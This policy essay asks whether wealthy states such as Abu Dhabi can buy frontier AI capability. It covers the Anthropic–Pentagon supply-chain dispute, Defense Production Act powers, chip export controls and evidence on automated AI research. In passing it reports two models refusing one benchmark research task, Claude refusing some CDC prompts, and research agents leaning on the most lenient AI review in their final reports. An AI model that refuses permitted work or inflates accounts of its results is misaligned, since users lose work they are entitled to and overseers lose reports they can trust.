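Much of the work that governments and companies want from AI can tolerate an interruption like the one in June. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. Some businesses had already built it into their work and stopped mid-task, but they had taken an avoidable risk by relying on a brand-new product. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Tony Blair Institute's view that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI.

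Eighteen days is about 5% of a year. ADNOC could accept that in planning oil fields, since its plans used to take months, but less easily in its trading forecasts. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for less than nine hours a year, so it needs a second model ready to take over.

Renting is least reliable for cyber defence. The US government withheld Mythos 5 because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is also why a defender would want it. A government is therefore most likely to withhold the models that are hardest to replace. Meanwhile, attackers can download open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

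Ukraine has experienced something similar with satellite communications. In October 2026 Starshield, SpaceX's military service, stopped working properly for Ukrainian terminals moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour, which slowed the drones that intercept Russian ones. Ukraine reported that normal service had returned on 24 October, but President Zelensky said on 12 November that the limit was back, according to hansboserup's *Who Decides Whether Ukraine's Drones Can Fly*. Elon Musk said the US military and the president controlled such limits, and Trump denied responsibility. The service stayed on throughout, as Musk had promised in 2025.

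ADNOC's agreement includes help with cyber security from OpenAI. That help would probably continue in a crisis with Iran, because Abu Dhabi and Washington are on the same side. It would be much less dependable in a dispute with Washington, for instance over Emirati investments in China. Without OpenAI, ADNOC could still study reservoirs with ENERGYai, a system it developed with an Abu Dhabi company around a model with 70 billion weights and more than 50 years of its own data. ENERGYai would not replace OpenAI's help against hackers.

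## What the American and Chinese states can command

According to Mondaq, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June 2026 giving it 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, and the company switched the model off for everyone. The letter cost the government almost nothing. The right to give such an order is not for sale, so MGX could not have bought the same result with its whole $49 billion fund.

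A host state can use its authority over AI companies in four ways. It can block a sale or transfer, compel a company to supply something, fund work that it wants done, or direct companies' choices of chips, investors and partners without owning the companies. Blocking a sale keeps capability from a buyer, and compelling supply moves it from a company to the state, but neither produces a better model. Funding work or directing companies' choices can produce one if the support reaches people who know how to build it.

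### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a satisfied customer of Anthropic until late 2025. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That is about one four-thousandth of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing, so the Pentagon had little leverage as a paying customer.

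Anthropic's contract terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and take part in offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

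Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, called the concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. His under secretary, Emil Michael, objected that Anthropic had offered exceptions only if officers called in real time to request them. The Pentagon's position is reasonable on this point, since a commander can't wait for a company to answer a call, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

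On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

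### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

In August Judge Lin struck down the designation based on a 2010 defence procurement law. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, but she found that the government had instead punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had justified the label partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling the government had retreated from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

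The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing military work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

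Katsas had some technical basis for his worry. Training shapes what a model will refuse, and in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But every maker trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic has pressed this objection in asking the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that under the majority's reading the label could apply to nearly any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

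Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court is likely to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, one designation is void and the other remains in force.

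### What the Pentagon got

A ruling allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The ruling does not cover other federal agencies. In the California case, government lawyers conceded that military contractors could use Claude for their other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

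The Pentagon had asked for Claude without the two limits and did not get it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so the department still had a frontier model to use. But it had lost a product that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities", and other parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic's next product. By April, according to press reports in the court file, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were deploying Mythos, Anthropic's strongest line. Anthropic was also briefing officials on the model and helping to secure critical software at no charge to national security customers.

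Before the break, the Pentagon was in a stronger position as a user than ADNOC is under its agreement with OpenAI. Once Anthropic delivered a version of Claude for military systems, it could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, so it could enforce the two limits only through the contract. But the Pentagon could not improve its copy either. Each new version had to come from Anthropic as a complete replacement, so a government that kept its copy in defiance of the company would soon have an outdated model.

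The government could not compel Anthropic's staff, because an order to a company does not stop its researchers from resigning. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. If Anthropic had given in, some of its own staff might have left. The United States does restrict what Americans may do abroad in a related field, requiring a licence since October 2022 to help make advanced chips in China. Such a rule can keep people from taking their skills to a rival country, but it can't make them use those skills for the Pentagon.

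The punishment did not change Anthropic's mind either. The company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its valuation still rose by more than half between May and November, when it listed less than two months after its defeat in Washington.

### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other orders. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* stresses that the act covers more than military equipment and commandeering, and that the government could use it widely for AI.

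*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separately examines two demands the government could have made of Anthropic in February. The government could have ordered the company to supply the existing Claude without the contractual limits, or to retrain the model so that it no longer refused. The legal question is whether the act can force a company to provide a product it does not already make. Officials could argue that an unrestricted Claude is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it has never sold one. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the act defines services to include the development of critical technology, but courts often expect clearer language from Congress before they accept so large a power.

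The government never carried out the threat. Dodge, an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, said it had never used the act to make a company supply something the company considered unsafe, or to set a company's terms of service.

If a court upheld an order to retrain Claude, the Pentagon would depend on an unwilling team and would struggle to judge whether disappointing results came from the difficulty of the task or the team's reluctance. An order for computing time would be easier to enforce. A laboratory or cloud company would have to run the government's work ahead of other customers' work. The state would gain use of frontier models or the chips to train its own, but the total amount of computing would stay the same.

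Other parts of the act let the president add to the total by lending money or promising purchases so that companies build more capacity, which could include chip factories or power equipment. A Biden administration order used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, until Trump withdrew it in January 2025. According to Kaplan's December disclosure, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below that threshold.

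The act will lapse in December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). Trump has cited the act as evidence that he already has the authority to deal with dangerous AI.

### An early look at new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order inviting developers to show the government their strongest models before release. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

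The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval, so it gives officials no power to stop a release. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). In August, a White House official told CBS News that the review framework was final but would not describe it (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

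Thirty days is about a third of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the public frontier in early December. An American agency can therefore get, for free, a month's lead that a foreign government cannot buy. The arrangement is also less voluntary than it looks. Anthropic showed officials Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before release, but the Commerce Department still sent its letter ten days after Trump signed the order. Any laboratory considering whether to decline a review knows that officials can send a similar letter about its next model.

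Trump got a broader promise on 29 September, when executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. He called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and sets no penalties, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. In early December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments may make the models safer, but they do not give the state a copy of any of them.

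### Direction and money in China

Beijing uses its authority over companies more freely than Washington does, and no court is likely to overrule it as Judge Lin overruled Hegseth. It also spends far more on the industry's foundations. In 2024 the government raised 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion, for the third round of its national chip fund. MGX's AI fund is almost exactly the same size, but it buys shares in laboratories, chips and data centres, while the chip fund pays for factories and machinery.

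The money has created real capability. Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories make, and Chinese laboratories use them. But official direction can slow a laboratory down. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, which delayed the model's release by months, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's for inference.

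China also controls who may own its companies. It requires approval for foreign investment in Moonshot. Its clearest use of this power was in 2026, when it blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, for a reported $2 billion or more. Manus had agreed to the sale in December 2025 and had already moved its headquarters to Singapore. During the review, China reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country.

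The Manus case is the closest either government has come to directly retaining know-how. A travel ban can keep engineers in the country and away from a rival, but it can't make them productive.

Beijing's money has not yet made up for the harm that Washington's restrictions do to Chinese laboratories. The newest restriction covers chips they rent abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips rented abroad.

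A longer gap between releases means an older model for everyone who depends on Moonshot. If a laboratory releases a major model every six months, its newest one is on average three months old. With a release every twelve months, the average age is six months. The delay would therefore add about three months to the average lag, even if every new Kimi were as good at release as it would have been otherwise. Those affected would include governments that had planned to rely on free Chinese models.

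### Machines that China cannot buy

China could escape these limits by making enough advanced chips at home, and it has had the money to try for years. Its main obstacle is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips using light of a very short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres. The machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, then steers it through a vacuum with extremely smooth mirrors.

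Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. In Baldwin's terms, the machines are outside the scope of Chinese money. Chinese factories use older machines whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. These factories can still print fine lines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects, so a factory gets fewer good chips from the same equipment.

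Building an EUV machine in China is difficult for the same reasons that slowed Iraq's bomb and China's jet engines. The know-how is spread across ASML, the German company that makes its mirrors, and thousands of other suppliers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

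ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines reached the market in 2019. If China goes from a prototype in 2025 to chips by 2030, it will have taken about five years instead of eighteen. Money, state direction and recruitment may therefore save more than a decade, but five years is a long time in AI, and Chinese laboratories will be short of chips for most of it.

### A rich state with no laboratory

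Abu Dhabi has the same kinds of legal power at home as Washington and Beijing, but it has much less to use that power on.

| Use of authority | United States | China | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stopped Fable 5 and restricts chips for Chinese companies | Stopped Meta's purchase of Manus | Can stop a tenant from removing equipment |
| Compel | Threatened Anthropic with an untested use of the Defense Production Act | Reportedly kept two founders of Manus in the country | Can give orders to G42, which has no frontier model |
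| Fund | Agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million | Chip fund of about $47.5 billion | MGX's $49 billion fund, and K2 |
| Direct | Early review of models, by agreement | Pressed DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips | G42 dropped Huawei to satisfy Washington |

Abu Dhabi matches the others only in funding. In the last row, it was the government in Washington that gave the direction.

Jurisdiction has clearly been more useful than money for getting access to a frontier model or denying it to others. American officials got Mythos early and decided which organisations could have it back in June, and the state paid little for either. Abu Dhabi's shares in Anthropic give it no such say, and it can't buy jurisdiction. The closest option, G42's chance to become a "U.S. company", would put an Emirati firm under American authority.

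But jurisdiction helps a state only to the extent that it has valuable assets to control. South Korea has full authority over SK Telecom and LG, and its models still trail the frontier. The Netherlands has no leading laboratory, but because ASML is Dutch, it can refuse China something that $47.5 billion won't buy. Private investors and engineers built ASML and Anthropic over years, some of them with public help, before their governments had anything worth controlling. Money helped create these assets, but a state that starts spending now will still have to wait for its own to develop.

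### The cost of using authority

If a government uses these powers too often, it may drive away the people and money that made them valuable. Several groups made versions of this argument in support of Anthropic, including investors and technology trade associations that filed briefs at the appeals court. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former national security officials argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's global edge in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

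Investors have not pulled out so far. Anthropic's listing succeeded while one designation was still in force and June's shutdown was recent. A laboratory would also find it hard to leave the United States, because its suppliers, most of its staff and its stock market listing are American, and moving its weights abroad could require the government's permission.

Individual researchers can leave more easily. The June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who briefly lost the legal right to use a model that some of them had presumably helped to build. That may influence foreign researchers choosing between offers, though any effect on hiring would take years to show. Customers have reacted faster, as France's government did within days of the shutdown.

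China's interventions may do it more harm because its laboratories have fewer resources to spare. Moonshot needs computing power that is becoming harder to rent, and the approval requirement makes it harder to raise foreign money to pay for it. By intervening in Manus after it had moved to Singapore, Beijing also showed founders of similar companies that moving late does not put them beyond its reach. Some may stay in China and accept its terms, while others may leave before they have built anything Beijing wants to keep.

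## Whether automated AI research makes capability easier to buy

Good researchers have been the hardest part of a laboratory to buy. Meta needed pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars to attract them from other American companies, and few of them would have moved to Abu Dhabi for the same money. Chips are easier to buy, provided the US government allows the sale. During 2026, AI systems began to do much of the daily work at the leading laboratories. If they can also do the research, a rich buyer might be able to run them on purchased chips instead of recruiting researchers.

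### Renting researchers by the token

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), L Rudolf L makes the general argument that AI will make talent easier to buy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.) Capital in the essay means data centres, factories and software as well as money. Money buys such things easily but is poor at buying exceptional people. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but it fell far behind. AI that replaces labour would remove this difficulty, because anyone with enough chips could run as many copies of a good worker as they liked. L Rudolf L expects existing powers to become more effective and more entrenched as a result.

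OpenAI's use of its own agents gives an idea of what automated AI research costs. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher who worked with coding agents used more than $600 of tokens a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million a year. MGX could pay that for a thousand researchers with less than a fifth of the $10 billion a year it plans to invest.

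A buyer with automated AI research would still have to find a thousand researchers. OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, but they rarely did the high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged the results.

### Research that stays inside

A buyer who rents research labour also gets only the version on sale. The policy writer Dean Ball predicted in his February 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI, and almost entirely out of public view.

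METR's study of Anthropic supports that prediction. It found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had not released the models behind the speed-up, and it had finished training three of them between July and October. Staff who used the strongest one, which no customer could rent at any price, estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Those figures came from interviews and informal polls, and people tend to misjudge their own productivity, so 12 may well be too high.

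Customers also could not learn how it helped, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A lead like this can compound, because the best model helps find better methods, which produce a better model. Customers get each model months later, if at all.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L, restates the argument about wealth, assuming that everyone will have roughly equally good AI advisers. If everyone also had equally good AI researchers, progress would depend on how many chips each had. Anthropic's unreleased models are a reason to doubt that everyone will have equally good AI.

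### Chips and researchers in one formula

How far chips can make up for missing researchers depends on how easily one replaces the other. Economists often describe this with the following formula:

output = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is research labour, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. Output is the amount of effective research, not the capability of the resulting model. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily a laboratory swaps one input for the other when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

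Suppose α is 0.5 and a buyer starts with one unit of each input, which gives an output of 1. The buyer then raises K to 100 and hires nobody.

- If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5, and output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)^2 = 30.25.
- If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and output is 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98.

The same hundredfold purchase of chips multiplies research output by thirty if σ is 2 but only roughly doubles it if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited supply of chips could not more than double output.

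Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, extend the formula to AI researchers by counting L as the labour of a laboratory's people plus that of the AI copies its chips can run. The table applies this to the buyer with 100 units of compute and one unit of human labour, on the assumption that the buyer divides its chips between experiments and AI researchers in the most productive way.

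| Labour from each unit of compute spent on AI researchers | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI researchers | 30.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 units | 30.3 | 12.7 |
| 1 unit | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 100 units | 2,525 | 165 |

A buyer without a research team gains most from AI researchers when σ is low. In this illustrative calculation, going from none to one unit of labour per unit of compute raises output about 25-fold at σ = 0.5. At σ = 2 it raises output by only two-thirds, because the chips alone already produce most of that output.

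The laboratories' advantage from keeping better models to themselves grows with σ. Suppose a laboratory's AI researchers yield 100 units and the buyer's yield one. With the same number of chips, the laboratory does 50 times as much research if σ is 2 but only about three times as much if σ is 0.5, because it lacks the chips to run enough experiments. A state that is rich in chips is therefore better off if σ is below 1.

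### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, and got σ = 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got σ = −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and labour looked like near-perfect complements.

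The methods give different results because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to researchers' wages. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and companies bought far more compute per person, as they would if compute could replace researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that a near-full-scale experiment became more expensive. Companies still spent a larger share on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

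Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They did not know how much compute went into research, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they admit, this comes close to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the estimate based on that number could be badly wrong.

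The other estimate is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which narrowly makes compute and researchers complements. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but the difference would matter to a buyer deciding how many researchers it can do without.

### How well public models do research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Its eight tasks included selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test described each experiment, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on one H100 chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard.

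Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their salaries. Opus 5.5 is sold to the public, so a buyer who cannot hire an expert can buy comparable judgment on small, well-defined problems for a few hundred dollars. This is some of the best evidence for L Rudolf L's argument.

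More money also seemed to help a little. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, the total cost rose by 53% and the model used compute about 1.4 times as efficiently. That gain equals about six weeks of progress at the current pace, though the uncertainty range includes no gain.

The pace of improvement favours the laboratories, however. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. At the old pace, a buyer using a model four months behind the best would have needed about 1.2 times as much compute to do the same research as with the best model. At the new pace, the buyer needs about 2.5 times as much.

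The tasks make AI look better than it is in some ways, because each had a clear score, which frontier research usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure. The quality of the final results, ignoring compute, showed no acceleration. A classifier labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

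Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to attempt one of the eight tasks. A buyer that rents AI models to do its research has to accept the supplier's decisions about what the models will work on.

### Where the money runs out

AI agents did much worse at research when nobody gave them a score to improve. A Princeton-led team took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. The agents read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The papers' human authors reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

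*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports that the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day, kept working on unpromising ideas, and spent less than half of their budgets. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the unspent money should still worry a buyer, because more funding would not have helped agents that could not think of a use for what they had.

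The agents also misjudged their own papers. They ran the drafts through several AI review tools and gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and they cited it in their final reports, according to R&D World. An experienced team would discount that review, but a fund with chips and no team might base its next training run on the results. Cohen and Levinthal's point about absorptive capacity applies to AI researchers as much as to human ones.

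METR's "expenditure horizon" is the largest research budget on which an AI agent gets more improvement per dollar than people do. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By a rough estimate, people needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. The agents could spend up to $10,000 a run, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At those levels, a buyer with a billion dollars would still do better to hire people. The models tested are older than Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, so the current figure is probably higher.

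One thing automated AI research still lacks is the ability to choose problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. In this model, a more efficient AI does more of the automated work with each chip, and a more capable one reduces the share of tasks that need people. A buyer can make up for lower efficiency by adding chips, but more chips don't make the AI more capable. For example, if choosing problems takes a tenth of a team's time and AI does the rest instantly, the team works at most ten times faster. A buyer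 with nobody able to choose good problems gets none of that speed-up.

### OpenAI's sudden improvement

The most dramatic sign of acceleration came from OpenAI's published pretraining losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits a trend to the figures for 13 models, excluding OpenAI's internal model. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

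In a footnote to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and compute investments, and in smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues that METR should have considered this ordinary explanation first. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of human research may have paid off at once, with plenty of unused compute to apply it to. There is also a question about the measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it.

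If OpenAI and gw are right, the jump came from years of human skill, which a newcomer lacks. If automation did more than OpenAI thinks, the newcomer is still no better off, because the AI that did the work was inside the company. OpenAI also expects that AI could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics once the company's models passed a certain level of loss. The first laboratory to reach such a threshold might use up the easiest discoveries before it rented the model to anyone.

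### When a full AI researcher might arrive

Forecasts of full automation now differ by more than a decade. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. Less than three months later, METR published its findings on Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward sharply.

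Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, a company has one when it would rather lose all its human researchers than lose its AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

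Others expect slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than such forecasts imply. Naam's earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

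These dates matter to Abu Dhabi because Stargate UAE is due to reach its full gigawatt in early 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right, a laboratory will probably have a superhuman researcher before all the chips are running, and that laboratory will have little reason to sell access to it to a rival developer. Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 for AI development already suggest this. If Erdil is right, MBZUAI has more than ten years to train people who can direct AI researchers.

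Lifland and colleagues also warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and perhaps its weights. An intelligence service might therefore obtain technology that a sovereign wealth fund could not buy, though it would still need the chips to use it.

### What would tell the two arguments apart

A narrowing gap on public leaderboards would not be enough, because laboratories withhold their best models.

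The expenditure horizon, meaning the largest research budget that AI agents can spend as productively as a good human team, would be a more useful early sign. If agents running on public models reached a horizon of $10 million on open-ended research, buyers could purchase research labour directly. A horizon that stayed in the thousands of dollars would mean that rich buyers still had to recruit researchers.

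MBZUAI could provide the stronger test if it trains its next few models with a team of about the present size and uses publicly available AI for most of the research. It publishes the training data and code for its K2 models, so outsiders can work out roughly how much compute each one took and how much of its training data a stronger model generated. If the compute the institute needs for a given score falls at least as fast as it does for the leading laboratories, its chips are substituting for the researchers it could not hire. If the institute improves but the laboratories improve faster, their lead is compounding. This comparison would require the laboratories to disclose how much compute their internal models use, which they rarely do.

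## Wealth and AI as sources of power

Abu Dhabi has had oil money for about sixty years, but its AI models trail the frontier, while Anthropic, founded in 2021, leads it. One explanation is that AI is the newest use for existing wealth, so rich buyers will eventually catch up. Another is that skill at building AI is itself a source of power and attracts money. A third possibility is that power lies with whoever controls something every buyer needs, such as advanced chips or the licence to import them.

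### The case for wealth

Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argued that chips will replace the exceptional people whom money has always struggled to buy. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect land, energy and data centres to gain value as human work loses it. They warn in one chapter that today's power structures could then become permanent, because nobody could rise by talent any more.

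AI companies' fundraising fits this view. According to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), Gulf funds have supplied Silicon Valley with capital since the 2008 financial crisis, and Gulf money for American AI companies grew fivefold in 2024. Large American technology companies have spent far more. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, put $496.7 billion into data centres and other fixed assets, according to the Turkish market report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. That was almost all of the $498 billion in cash their operations brought in over the same months.

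Money has also enabled large companies to recover from failures, as Meta did after Llama 4. But according to Phenomenal World, the Gulf's holdings in Silicon Valley brought little technology back to the region, and Gulf firms stayed far from the frontier. If wealth is decisive, the difference between Meta and the Gulf firms still needs to be explained.

### The case for skill

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the lead on the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot, founded in 2023, ranked above Google. A leading company can choose among investors and offer them shares that carry little control.

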